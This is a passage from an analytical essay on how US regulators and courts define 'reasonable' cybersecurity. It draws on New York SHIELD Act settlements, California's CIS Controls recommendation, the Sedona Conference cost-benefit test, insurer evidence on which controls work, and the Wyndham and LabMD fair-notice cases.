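Personal Touch, a home-care company, had been warned in writing about its security more than once before it was attacked in January 2021. On 20 January, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet, and within a week the attacker had copied thousands of files and encrypted 35 servers. According to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the company, a consultant's risk assessment ten months before the attack had found five high-risk and fourteen moderate weaknesses. One of the high-risk weaknesses was the lack of multifactor authentication for email and remote access, which another security firm had also rated as high risk in 2018. The company's own employees missed it in their 2018 and 2019 assessments.

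An outside assessment like this is more useful to an enforcer than a general framework in one respect, because a specialist has already applied general principles to the company's own systems and ranked the results. The company can hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Ignoring such warnings can be expensive. *A year in review*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), counts over $8.2 million in New York penalties for alleged failures to respond to multiple security alerts from third parties.

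It is less clear that a second factor would have stopped the attack on Personal Touch. The attacker got in through a spreadsheet that an employee opened on a laptop, not by logging in from outside with a stolen password. Causation would matter in a private negligence suit, but not under the SHIELD Act.

The findings also cover a second incident, in which a software vendor left a file of employees' Social Security numbers open to the internet. A former employee found the file in May 2022 by searching Google for their own name. Personal Touch had no agreement with the vendor. The missing agreement is one of the few failures that an investigator can match directly to the SHIELD Act, whose administrative safeguards include binding service providers by contract.

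Refuah Health Center's case depended much more on federal rules. According to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2024) with Refuah, which provides medical care to underserved communities, attackers first reached a system for viewing security-camera footage protected by a four-digit code. They then used an administrator login belonging to a former IT vendor. The vendor had not worked for Refuah since 2014, nobody had changed the password for at least eleven years, and the account had no second authentication factor.

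The attorney general listed eleven provisions of HIPAA's security rule that Refuah had violated, and one provision on notifying patients. The attorney general probably listed them partly because the SHIELD Act lets regulated entities meet its security requirement by complying with rules such as HIPAA's.

Applying HIPAA still required judgement. One provision requires procedures to verify that people seeking access are who they claim to be but, like NIST's outcome for logins, does not specify what verification is sufficient. Another requires security measures that reduce risk to "a reasonable and appropriate level". The federal rule gave the accusation a structure and a basis in binding law, but someone still had to decide that a password alone was not enough for an administrator's account.

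Cases about missing software updates need less interpretation. The online retailer Filters Fast lost its customers' card details through a flaw in vBulletin, a program for running online forums. According to the attorney general's chronology, quoted in Dissent's *NY* (2021) on DataBreaches.Net, a forensic firm found that NIST had rated the flaw "critical" and that a patch had been available for three years before the attack. Workplace Privacy Report's *NY Attorney General Announces Settlement After Website Data Breach* (2021) confirms that the attorney general acted under the SHIELD Act. NIST therefore appears in a New York case, but for its rating of a single flaw, which is unrelated to its Cybersecurity Framework.

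US Radiology had less time to act than Filters Fast, but it still had plenty. The Record's *NY AG issues $450k penalty to US Radiology* reports that SonicWall, which made US Radiology's firewall, announced a vulnerability in January 2021 and that US Radiology did not fix it. A thief took patients' records that December, according to Audacy's *Windsong partner pays for not protecting data*.

Two different groups attacked Albany ENT & Allergy Services with ransomware ten days apart in 2023. The practice had outsourced its security to two vendors, and the HIPAA Journal reports that the one employee responsible for dealing with the vendors had no IT experience or training. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $2.25 Million from Capital Region Health Care Provider* faults the practice for not monitoring the vendors, who, among other failures, installed critical updates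 late.

### A short list of missing controls

| Company | People affected | Failures | Payment to New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters Fast | About 320,000, including 16,500 New Yorkers | Critical flaw left unpatched | $200,000, half of it suspended |
| EyeMed | 2.1 million, including 98,632 New Yorkers | No second factor on an email account; weak password; poor logs; old data | $600,000 |
| Personal Touch | 753,107 notified, including 316,845 New Yorkers | No second factor for email or remote access; poor monitoring; no encryption; weak control of vendors | $350,000 |
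| Refuah | Over 260,740, including 175,077 New Yorkers | No second factor on an old administrator account; poor logs; no encryption | $450,000, of which $100,000 suspended |
| US Radiology | 198,260, including 92,540 New Yorkers | Known firewall flaw left open | $450,000 |
| Albany ENT | 213,935 New Yorkers | Late updates; no second factor for some remote access; poor logs; poor encryption | $1 million, half of it suspended |

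Several of the six companies had the same security failures. Four lacked multifactor authentication on an important account or route into the network, and the same four kept poor logs or monitored their systems badly. Three left known flaws unpatched, and three left sensitive data unencrypted.

An enforcer using the CIS Controls would probably have found fault with the same companies, since the Controls cover all four subjects. But New York's approach differs from applying a framework because these cases all began with a breach, and investigators concentrated on how the thief got in and what made the damage worse. The resulting list is good evidence of which missing controls lead to harm. It gives much less guidance on a company that has the familiar controls but lacks one whose absence no thief has yet exploited.

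The payments don't reflect how far a company fell short of a benchmark either. EyeMed paid about $6 for each affected New Yorker and Personal Touch about $1.10, although Personal Touch had ignored more explicit warnings. OrthopedicsNY later paid $500,000, less than EyeMed, for a breach that affected more than 650,000 patients and employees (National Law Review, *New York Attorney General Reaches $500,000 Settlement with Orthopedics Practice*, 2026). A company's ability to pay matters in some cases. Filters Fast, for example, will owe a suspended $100,000 if it misstated its finances.

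All of these cases ended in settlements, so no judge ruled on the reasoning. EyeMed, Personal Touch and Refuah neither admitted nor denied the attorney general's findings. The findings show what her office considers unreasonable and is prepared to allege, but they establish less than a series of court judgments would.

In April 2023 the New York attorney general published a data security guide based on her office's cases. *The New York Attorney General Issues Guidance on Data Security Best Practices*, by Gesser, Liebermann and other lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, summarises it. The guide recommends multifactor authentication for administrators and for remote access, encryption, an inventory of where personal information is kept, and closing unused accounts. It is advisory, but it puts companies "on notice that they must take their data security obligations seriously". Gesser and colleagues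 think the office may become less forgiving of companies that have not adopted its recommendations.

The link between the guide and the CIS Controls comes from the Controls' publisher, the Center for Internet Security. Its blog post *The CIS Controls* presents them as a way to meet the attorney general's tips. The two do overlap, but a company that follows the Controls because of that post is relying on the publisher's view of New York law, not the attorney general's.

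### Three settlements over one breach

EyeMed settled with three sets of authorities over the same email account, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a general duty and a specific rule. In October 2022 it settled with a financial regulator, the New York Department of Financial Services (2022), whose cybersecurity regulation requires multifactor authentication for all users, or an equivalent or more secure control that the company's chief information security officer has approved in writing.

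Under that rule, the department just had to check whether the account had a second factor and, if not, whether a written approval existed. The attorney general needed other evidence, such as how EyeMed protected its VPN, because the SHIELD Act required only reasonable safeguards.

EyeMed paid the New York Department of Financial Services $4.5 million, after already agreeing to pay the state attorney general $600,000, according to Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Announces Significant Cybersecurity Settlement with EyeMed Vision Care* (2022). The department's clearer rule may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. The department's order also cited rules on risk assessment, data disposal and yearly certification of compliance, and the two offices have different penalty powers.

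In May 2023, the New Jersey Attorney General (2023) announced that EyeMed would pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation led by New Jersey, Oregon and Florida, which Pennsylvania had joined. According to the New Jersey Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), the states had investigated possible violations of HIPAA and of their own consumer-protection and personal-information laws. EyeMed's payments to authorities over the breach totaled $7.6 million, with well over half going to the authority that had the most specific rules.

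### California's 2016 report

California law also requires "reasonable security procedures and practices" without defining them. In February 2016 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, tried to define them in the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report*. The report covers 657 breaches between 2012 and 2015, which affected over 49 million of Californians' records. Its first recommendation describes the twenty CIS Controls of the time as a minimum for every organisation that collects or maintains personal information. It adds that failing to implement all the Controls that apply to an organisation's environment "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

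Applying the report would have made EyeMed's case simpler. According to the report, the CIS Controls at the time called for multifactor authentication on an organisation's email accounts, as well as for administrators and remote logins. An investigator could have started from that control and asked whether EyeMed had any good reason to think it did not apply.

The report makes a decent case for using the Controls as a priority list. Hacking and malicious software caused more than half of the breaches and exposed 90% of the records. The department matched these attacks to particular controls, such as patching and stronger logins. It also concluded that encrypting portable devices could have protected more than 2.7 million Californians whose data was on lost or stolen equipment.

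There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that lacking even one applicable control is unreasonable. The department looked only at organisations that had reported breaches, not at those that lacked the same controls and suffered no breach, so its data cannot show how much each control lowers the risk. Judge Hand's test would also require the cost of each control, which for a small organisation might exceed the expected harm.

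Law firms immediately noticed the change in tone. Cooley's *California Attorney General's 2016 Data Breach Report* (2016) said that the department had framed its "recommendation" as a directive. Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* called the department's report a "striking effort to regulate-by-report" that set out a bright-line rule.

The recommendation was not legally binding. A disclaimer in the opening pages tells readers not to treat the report as legal advice or as "policy of the State of California", and an attorney general cannot amend a statute by publishing a recommendation. A prosecutor could offer the report as evidence that the risks were well known and that expert opinion favoured the Controls, but the defendant could cite the disclaimer in response.

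A practical objection is that the twenty Controls contained more than a hundred sub-controls, too many for most small organisations to implement in full. The twentieth, for example, covered penetration tests and "red team" exercises, in which hired experts attack the organisation's systems, and a dentist's office could hardly afford these often. The report partly addresses this by telling organisations to choose sub-controls that fit their size, the complexity of their systems and the nature of their data. Its example is a small business that counts its computers by hand where a larger one would use automated tools.

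Letting the dentist choose which sub-controls fit makes the standard workable but removes most of its certainty. An investigator who disagrees with the choice has to explain why it was unreasonable, which again requires weighing costs and risks. The Controls still help, because the dentist has to explain each sub-control they left out.

CIS has since adopted a lower starting point, the first implementation group, which contains just over a third of the current catalogue. An enforcer who now cited the 2016 report to argue that a small firm needs every applicable control would be demanding more than CIS treats as the minimum.

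California's lawmakers did not adopt the 2016 definition either. The California Consumer Privacy Act exposes a business to penalties if its failure to maintain reasonable security causes a breach, but Byte Back's *New York's Investigation of Dunkin' Donuts Results in a Promise to Abide* (2020) notes that the act does not explain what counts as reasonable security. The state's cybersecurity audit rules, in force since 1 January 2026, are more specific. They require certain businesses to have auditors examine security components such as multifactor authentication, encryption and logging, where applicable. The largest businesses have until April 2028 to complete their first audit reports. A business may use an existing audit, and the rules give one based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 as an example, but the audit must also meet all of California's own requirements. The rules do not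 make the CIS Controls a legal minimum.

### Benchmarks in the remedies

An enforcer can use a benchmark to decide that a company fell short or to specify what it must do next. In its settlements, New York uses outside standards more freely to specify what a company must do. Its findings about EyeMed, for example, do not compare the company's testing with any standard, but the settlement requires a programme of penetration testing with repair practices "consistent with industry standards".

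Personal Touch accepted the most exact term, which requires it to fix a vulnerability within 30 days if the flaw scores at least 9.0 out of 10 on the severity scale used by NIST's vulnerability database. The same deadline applies to any flaw in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The company doesn't have to decide which flaws are serious, and the requirement extends to newly exploited flaws as the agency adds them to the catalogue.

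Refuah's settlement allows industry custom as an alternative to named controls. Refuah must require multifactor authentication for remote access, change its login credentials regularly and audit its access policies twice a year. It may replace any of these with an "equivalent, widely adopted industry measure" if the person in charge of security approves the substitute in writing and documents why it is at least as secure. Refuah can therefore replace an obsolete control, and an investigator can check the written reasons.

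EyeMed's settlement with New York requires the company to change its passwords at least every 90 days. NIST's digital identity guidelines have advised against routine password changes since 2017, because people forced to change passwords often tend to choose weaker ones. New York was evidently not copying NIST, and a company that used the settlement as a model would have to go against NIST's advice.

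Both Refuah and Personal Touch must hire independent assessors who use "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession". An assessor might well choose the NIST framework or the CIS Controls, so a named framework can be used to assess a company's security after the settlement even though the attorney general did not use one to find fault. Some settlements also set minimum spending on the company's security programme. Refuah must spend $1.2 million over five fiscal years and Albany ENT $2.25 million over five years, or each must pay the suspended part of its penalty.

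These settlement terms are poor evidence of what the law required of other companies. To avoid a lawsuit, a company may agree to more than the law requires, and the attorney general may want a margin of safety from a company that has already failed. Personal Touch would violate its settlement if it took 40 days to fix a critical flaw, but whether another New York company would violate the SHIELD Act by taking that long depends on how exposed the system was, what data it held and how hard the repair was. US Radiology left its firewall open for about eleven months, so the attorney general could find fault with that delay without a 30-day rule.

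## Measuring the gap between a company's practice and a framework

Most shortfalls are harder to judge than US Radiology's eleven-month delay. The retailer with a second login factor on 870 of 1,000 accounts falls short of a CIS safeguard, but few enterprises can apply every Control to every system, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Defining "Reasonable" Security with a Risk Assessment Method*. An assessor has to establish which safeguards the company lacked and then decide which of them a careful company would have had.

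### From a framework to a list of gaps

The assessor first sets the date as of which to measure the company's practice. The *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), from the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal research institute, proposes judging a company as of the time of its alleged failure. In a breach case, that is normally the time of the breach. If a regulator acts without a breach, it is the time of the events behind the accusation.

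The date of the incident determines which version of the framework applies. In August 2020, the first implementation group of the CIS Controls had 43 safeguards, according to the Center for Internet Security (2020), and it now has 56. An investigator who applied today's list to a theft from that autumn could fault a small company for lacking safeguards that CIS did not then expect of every enterprise.

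Next, the assessor selects the controls that fit the company. With the CIS Controls, that means choosing an implementation group. Headcount alone is a poor guide to that choice. One of the Sedona Conference's hypothetical companies has 22 employees but holds detailed loan files on about 20 million borrowers, so a list meant for a typical small business would be far too short.

Assessors nearly always need to tailor a framework to the company. When Indiana University's cybersecurity research centre, CACR, built an assessment programme for the state's local governments, it found that it could not reasonably apply any existing standard whole, not even the CIS Controls (CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*). An assessor who leaves out a control should write down why before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, the assessor can too easily drop controls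 because the company lacks them, or keep an unsuitable one because the company failed it.

The assessor then gathers evidence that each control was working on the chosen date. A policy that requires a second login factor shows what management intended. An export of account settings shows which accounts had one, and login records can show whether anybody got in without it. Software can do some of this work. The scanner described in the Center for Internet Security's *Building a Reasonable Cyber Defense Program* compares a system's settings with recommended ones and reports a conformance score. However, the company may already have repaired the system by the time a scan is run after a breach, so the assessor also needs old scan reports, backups and change records.

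Each entry in the resulting list should identify the systems that lacked the control, how long they had lacked it, who knew, and what the company did instead. The last item can be decisive, because a different safeguard may have worked just as well.

Finally, the assessor asks which gaps mattered. Suppose that 118 of the retailer's 130 unprotected accounts belong to an obsolete system that holds nothing of value, and the other twelve belong to the people who run the customer database. Fixing the 118 would raise the retailer's score from 87% to 98.8% but barely reduce the risk, while fixing the twelve would raise it to only 88.2% but remove most of the danger to customers. An enforcement case based on the percentage would therefore mainly penalize the retailer for the harmless accounts.

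The assessor should record separately whether a gap contributed to a particular theft, in case a customer sues for negligence.

### The Sedona test

The Sedona Conference calls security unreasonable if another control would have burdened the company and others by less than it would have benefited the claimant and others. It writes the test as

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

where

- B is the burden of the controls, including their cost
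- P is the probability of harm
- H is the magnitude of the harm
- the subscript 1 marks the controls the company had at the time, and 2 marks the additional or alternative controls it is accused of lacking.

The left side is the added burden and the right side is the reduction in expected harm. This applies Learned Hand's comparison to a change in security, so it allows for controls that reduce a risk without removing it.

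Suppose a control costs $300,000 a year, a breach would do $20 million of harm, and the company's existing security leaves a 4% chance of a breach each year. The expected harm is 4% of $20 million, or $800,000 a year. If the control cuts the probability to 1%, the expected harm falls to $200,000. The $600,000 saving is more than the control costs, so the company was unreasonable not to have it. If the control cuts the probability only to 3%, the expected harm falls to $600,000. The $200,000 saving is less than the control costs, so the company could reasonably do without it.

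The answer changes at a probability of 2.5%, where the saving equals the cost. The Sedona Conference resolves a tie in the company's favour. An assessor therefore needs to know only whether this control would have lowered the yearly probability by more than 1.5 percentage points, not its exact effect.

The burden of a safeguard can be much larger than its purchase price. In one of the Sedona Conference's scenarios, the start-up with the loan files knows about a flaw in its main product and leaves it for the next scheduled overhaul. An emergency repair would have cost $5,000, with a 59% chance of putting the product out of service for two days. Customers got $35,000 of value from the product each day, so the expected loss from downtime was $41,300 and the total burden was $46,300. The repair would have cut the chance of a harmful breach from 12.2% to 1.7%. With $740,000 at stake, that reduction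 was worth $77,700. The start-up loses because this benefit exceeds the burden, but the margin is $31,400, compared with $72,700 if only the repair bill is counted.

The company's ability to afford the control is not a direct factor in the test. A firm whose work is of little use to anyone might have to buy protection that would bankrupt it, while a struggling clinic could argue that paying for the control would deprive its patients of care.

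Under the Sedona Conference's test, a claimant can skip the cost-benefit calculation by showing that an industry custom called for the missing control and that its absence increased the risk of a breach. The company then has to justify itself. It can dispute the custom, show that its risks were different or less serious, prove that it used something at least as effective, or show that the cost-benefit calculation favors it. Breaking a binding rule that required a specific control creates a presumption of unreasonableness, which the company can rebut if the applicable law allows. Departing from regulators' guidance doesn't create that presumption.

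Showing a gap between a company's practice and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the CIS Controls does not by itself place this burden of proof on the company. The enforcer must also show either that other companies had generally closed the same gap or that the benefits of closing it outweighed the costs.

The Sedona Conference Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test offers its formula only as a proposal and accepts that a statute's wording may require a different analysis. The SHIELD Act does not mention the formula. An enforcer can still use the formula to organise evidence, and a company accused on that basis can at least see which number to dispute.

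### Where the probabilities come from

The Sedona Conference anticipates the cynical objection that judges will choose whatever probability produces the result they want. It answers that security professionals have broad experience estimating likelihoods, and it lists several methods. One of them, Factor Analysis for Information Risk (FAIR), combines experts' estimates of factors such as how common an attack is, how strong the attackers are and how well the controls resist them.

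One of the drafters' scenarios gives the cynic some support. A medical testing laboratory leaves a billing manager's computer poorly secured because its largest client's billing software won't run otherwise. Attackers use the computer to steal the records of 2.5 million patients. Both sides use FAIR, and they agree that such a breach would do $10 million of harm to patients and that securing the computer would have meant losing the client, worth $1.8 million a year in profit.

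| | Yearly probability without the fix | With the fix | Expected harm avoided | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States' expert | 29.2% | 1% | $2,820,000 | Unreasonable |
| Laboratory | 13.2% | 10.5% | $270,000 | Not unreasonable |

The method doesn't show which estimate is right. In the scenario, the judge might believe the states because many hackers knew about the software's weaknesses, or the laboratory because of its history of audits and penetration tests. Either would be ordinary evidence about foreseeability, and the percentages add little to it.

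The $1.8 million burden figure is doubtful too. The test counts burdens on everybody, and a rival laboratory would presumably have picked up some of the lost work, so the net burden was probably lower.

Estimates of harm may be even weaker. Public estimates of the cost of a breach run from $0.58 to $200 or more per record, according to the Sedona Conference, and mostly measure costs to the breached company and its insurers, not to the people in the records. For a company with 100,000 records, that is $58,000 to $20 million or more. The $300,000 control in the earlier example could be well worth buying at the top of that range but never at the bottom, where it would cost more than the breach.

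The most defensible approach is to find the probability of harm at which the control would have been worth its cost, then compare it with the plausible estimates. If the control was worth buying under all of them, the enforcer has a strong case without a precise probability. This is probably true for the twelve database administrators without a second factor, because protecting twelve accounts is cheap. If the control was worth buying under only some of the estimates, as with the laboratory, the enforcer would do better to look for a warning, a custom or a binding rule.

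### Estimating the risk beforehand

The laboratory had assessed the risk of the billing computer before the breach, but it counted only the harm to itself and left out its patients' losses. The Sedona Conference describes this omission as common practice.

Duty of Care Risk Analysis, or DoCRA, tries to correct it. The Center for Internet Security built its own assessment method, CIS RAM, on DoCRA. Charfoos, Cronin and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Defining Reasonable Cybersecurity*, set out three principles that an analysis must follow:

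- It must consider everyone whom the risk could harm.
- The company must reduce risks to a level at which nobody would need a remedy.
- A safeguard must not be more burdensome than the risk it protects against.

A company that uses CIS RAM first decides how much risk would be acceptable to everyone it might harm. It then scores each risk by likelihood and impact, and scores the recommended safeguard and its alternatives in the same way. If it keeps the results, an investigator can see what the company expected and why it chose one safeguard over another.

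CIS RAM and the Sedona test can disagree. CIS RAM lets a company define a level of impact low enough to need no further protection, but the Sedona test has no such threshold. If a $100 control would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, the Sedona test requires it even if the company had classed the harm as negligible. Conversely, DoCRA's third principle, read literally, would permit the $300,000 control that lowers the breach probability only from 4% to 3%, because the control costs less than the whole $800,000 risk. The Sedona test does not require that control, because it costs more than the $200,000 by which it reduces the risk.

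DoCRA has had some influence on state enforcement. Charfoos and colleagues list five settlements from 2021 to 2023 that used its principles, all involving Pennsylvania. New York joined the settlement with Herff Jones, and six states and the District of Columbia took part in the one with the convenience-store chain Wawa. Like the standards in New York's own settlements, the principles mainly governed what the companies had to do after settling.

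The DoCRA Council's *The DoCRA Standard* (2021) is version 0.6, a draft for public comment. Chris Cronin, of the security firm HALOCK, also co-wrote the CIS guide and helped edit the Sedona Commentary, so the documents did not arrive at their similar approaches independently.

### Evidence that controls reduce breaches

An assessor can rely less on expert judgement if there is data on how much a control helps. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) offers one kind of evidence in its Community Defense Model. As its *CIS Community Defense Model v2.0…Coming to a Computer Near You* describes, CIS took five leading types of attack from Verizon's breach reports and broke each into techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. CIS then worked out which of its safeguards defend against each technique.

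The Center for Internet Security (2021) found that the first implementation group defends against 78% of the techniques used in ransomware attacks. The figures for the other four attack types range from 77% for malware to 86% for web application hacking and insider misuse. Government Technology reports that implementing every safeguard raises the ransomware figure to 92%. The first group therefore provides most of the coverage, which supports using it as a small company's starting point.

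These percentages count techniques, not breaches prevented. The model did not compare companies that had the safeguards with companies that lacked them, and an attacker needs only one working route. An assessor who treated 78% as the reduction in breach probability would cut the 4% in the earlier example to 0.9%, which the model does not support. The mapping also undervalues basic safeguards. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* points out that keeping an inventory of equipment and software may not count as a defence in ATT&CK, although other safeguards depend on it.

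Insurers can observe actual losses. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

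| Control | Incident ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The largest ratio compares the 96% of companies that enforced secure settings with the few that didn't, and those few may have been badly run in many other ways. Oddly, a quick deadline for patching critical flaws had a weaker association with fewer incidents than a quick deadline for patching less dangerous ones. Probably only unusually diligent companies set the second, tougher deadline, and they avoided incidents partly because of everything else they did. Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately and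 warns against multiplying the ratios.

The adoption rates may be as useful to an enforcer as the ratios. Nearly all the companies reported enforcing secure settings, which is decent evidence of a custom, and a company that did not enforce them had departed from it. A seven-day deadline for high-severity flaws was clearly not customary, though it might be sensible.

Multifactor authentication, the most prominent control in New York's cases, did surprisingly poorly. Requiring it only for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which means companies with that requirement had slightly more incidents than those without it. Companies that required it for remote logins, administrators and critical data together did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

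*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) compared that result with others in a review of 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. A study of Microsoft accounts found that a second factor reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. A study of Google accounts found that device-based methods stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies lose some of the benefit when they roll out the control inconsistently, or that Marsh McLennan's clients faced more capable attackers.

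In the earlier example, whether the $300,000 control is justified depends on which study is used. Dividing 4% by 1.44 gives about 2.8%, and that reduction would save $244,000 a year, less than the control costs. A 99% reduction would save $792,000, but only if every breach began with a compromised account. Both calculations assume that the control caused the difference, which the insurance data cannot establish.

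In the review, reducing the number of ways in from outside, such as by closing unused network connections, and installing patches quickly had the strongest and most consistent results. In one survey, 42% of companies with six basic controls, including strong passwords, updates and two-factor logins, reported attacks, compared with 80% of other companies. But much of the risk had little to do with security choices. In a study of web-hosting companies, size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

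None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Most of the industry studies came from firms with something to sell, and Woods and Seymour both work for Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they use. They note that the results nevertheless favour routine maintenance over products, which is not the finding a vendor would prefer.

The evidence for secure settings is the most persuasive because it comes from several methods with different weaknesses. Secure settings rank first in Marsh McLennan's claims data, academic studies link open network ports to compromised systems, and the Center for Internet Security's model rates secure settings as important against all five types of attack. For most other controls, the evidence indicates whether they help but not by how much. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one, so an assessor should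 record how many systems the control covered and how quickly staff acted, as well as whether the control existed.

### How assessments go wrong

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, can distort every number in the Sedona test. Before a breach, the control that cuts the probability from 4% to 3% is worth $200,000 a year, less than its $300,000 cost. After one, an assessor who knows that the control would have stopped the thief is tempted to compare that cost with the full $20 million loss, a comparison almost any control would pass.

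Hindsight bias shows when an assessor treats the attack as certain, cites warnings published after the breach, or examines only the control that would have stopped this attacker. Charfoos and colleagues add that a company may have judged its control reasonable without comparing it with every alternative that a plaintiff can later propose. One remedy is to have a second assessor rank the gaps without knowing how the attacker got in. The company's earlier risk assessments and warnings from outsiders also help because they record what people thought at the time. But a company is not excused because it never looked for a risk, since the Sedona test covers risks that were "reasonably knowable" as well as known ones.

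A second common error is to rely only on policies, certificates and managers' answers to questionnaires as evidence that a company carries out its controls. Even Marsh McLennan's patching question is about the company's target, not how long its staff actually take. An assessor can correct this error by testing a sample, such as twenty critical flaws, and checking the date on which the company fixed each one against its policy. According to the Sedona Conference, a well-designed control doesn't protect a company that carried it out badly, if doing it properly would have been worth the cost. Its example is a company that requires extra training for everyone who handles certain data but misses the staff at one location.

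Companies can also pass an assessment by choosing what it covers. DNA Diagnostics Center, a genetic-testing company, had an inventory and a penetration test done before its breach, but both covered only active customer data. Kelley Drye's *DNA Diagnostics Center Settles Data Breach with Ohio and Pennsylvania Attorneys General* reports that they missed old databases that held sensitive personal information in plain text. The hacker got in through a VPN that should no longer have been in use and took the data out through a decommissioned server.

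It is a sign of a narrow scope if the asset list contains only systems in current use, or if nobody can say where data from an acquired business went. The assessor can compare the list with sources that the security team didn't write, such as network scans, backup records, supplier invoices and acquisition contracts. If the company uses NIST's framework, the assessor should also check the company's Target Profile for missing outcomes.

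An outdated version of a framework can mislead, whether the company or the enforcer relies on it. A company may rely on a certificate issued against a list that its publisher has since replaced, and an enforcer may cite California's 2016 report, which refers to twenty Controls, although CIS now has eighteen. A report that names a framework without giving its version or date is a warning sign. The assessor should record both and, if the version changed during the period in question, check whether the gap exists under each version.

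Evidence about effectiveness also goes out of date. Marsh McLennan notes that newer products have superseded the endpoint security tools in its study, so the ratio of 2.23 it found for them is relevant to a breach in 2021 but much less relevant to what a company should have installed since.

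## Giving fair notice and writing an order a court will enforce

An enforcer that has carefully measured a company's shortfall can still lose in court. The company can argue that it could not have known beforehand what security the law required, or that the enforcer's order doesn't make clear what the company must now do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has faced both arguments and won on the first but lost on the second.

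### Wyndham's claim that it had no notice

In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times. According to the FTC, they took payment-card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The agency sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham's security was an unfair practice. Some of the alleged failures were very basic, such as one hotel's use of "micros", the name of the software's developer, as both the user name and the password for remote access.

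The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids punishing people under a law that doesn't give them fair notice of what it prohibits. Wyndham argued that it lacked this notice because the FTC had never told it which security measures it needed. The Third Circuit rejected the argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The court ruled before trial and took the FTC's allegations as true, so it decided only that the case could go on, not whether Wyndham had broken the law.

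How much notice a company is owed depends partly on who interprets the law. When judges defer to an agency's interpretation, the company is entitled to know that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty", because the agency may choose a stricter reading than a court would. Wyndham wanted this higher level of notice. But it had also argued, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC rule or decision on cybersecurity deserved deference. The judges took Wyndham at its word. If they had to interpret the statute themselves, they reasoned, Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. (In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. By the Third Circuit's logic, the lower level of notice should now be the usual one in cases brought directly under a statute.)

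A civil law that regulates business meets that lower level unless it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all. The FTC's unfairness test passed. The court read it as a cost-benefit analysis, very close to Judge Hand's formula, that weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against the cost of stronger security. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful.

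Wyndham was a clear case. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at all at critical points in its network and had left certain customer files unencrypted. The court thought the legal risk should have been "painfully clear" after the second attack. The retailer with a second login factor on 870 of its 1,000 accounts would have a much better argument that it lacked fair notice.

Two kinds of document helped the FTC. Its 2007 guidebook for businesses recommended firewalls, strong passwords and prompt patching, and suggested that companies consider encryption. The guidebook did not describe any of these as a legal requirement, but the court thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its practices might fail the test. The FTC had also published four or five complaints about unfair data security before the first attack. The court compared one of them, a 2006 complaint against the payment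 processor CardSystems Solutions, with the complaint against Wyndham and found a close match for every allegation.

But the court found the consent orders that had settled those earlier cases "of little use" to a company trying to learn what the law already required, because the settling companies had admitted nothing and the terms dealt with future conduct. The judges also questioned whether it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to read FTC complaints, but they didn't have to decide because Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them.

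A NIST or CIS document published before the conduct could give notice like the guidebook, though perhaps with less weight, since neither body administers the statute. A public complaint about the same failure at a similar company probably gives better notice. New York's settlements combine findings with requirements for future conduct, and under the Third Circuit's reasoning the findings are the part useful for notice.

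### Why LabMD's order failed

LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services and later arranged for the FTC to receive a copy.

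In its 2013 complaint, the FTC used the LimeWire incident to challenge LabMD's security as a whole. It listed seven broad failures, such as inadequate training, and alleged that they were unreasonable when "taken together". An administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved actual or likely injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

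The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Judge Tjoflat wrote the opinion in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The court assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory's security had been unfair, but still struck down the order.

He argues that orders have to be specific because of the penalties for violating them. A company that violated an FTC order faced up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued, so a single failure lasting a year could cost about $15.1 million. A court can also hold a company in contempt for disobeying an injunction, but only on clear and convincing evidence.

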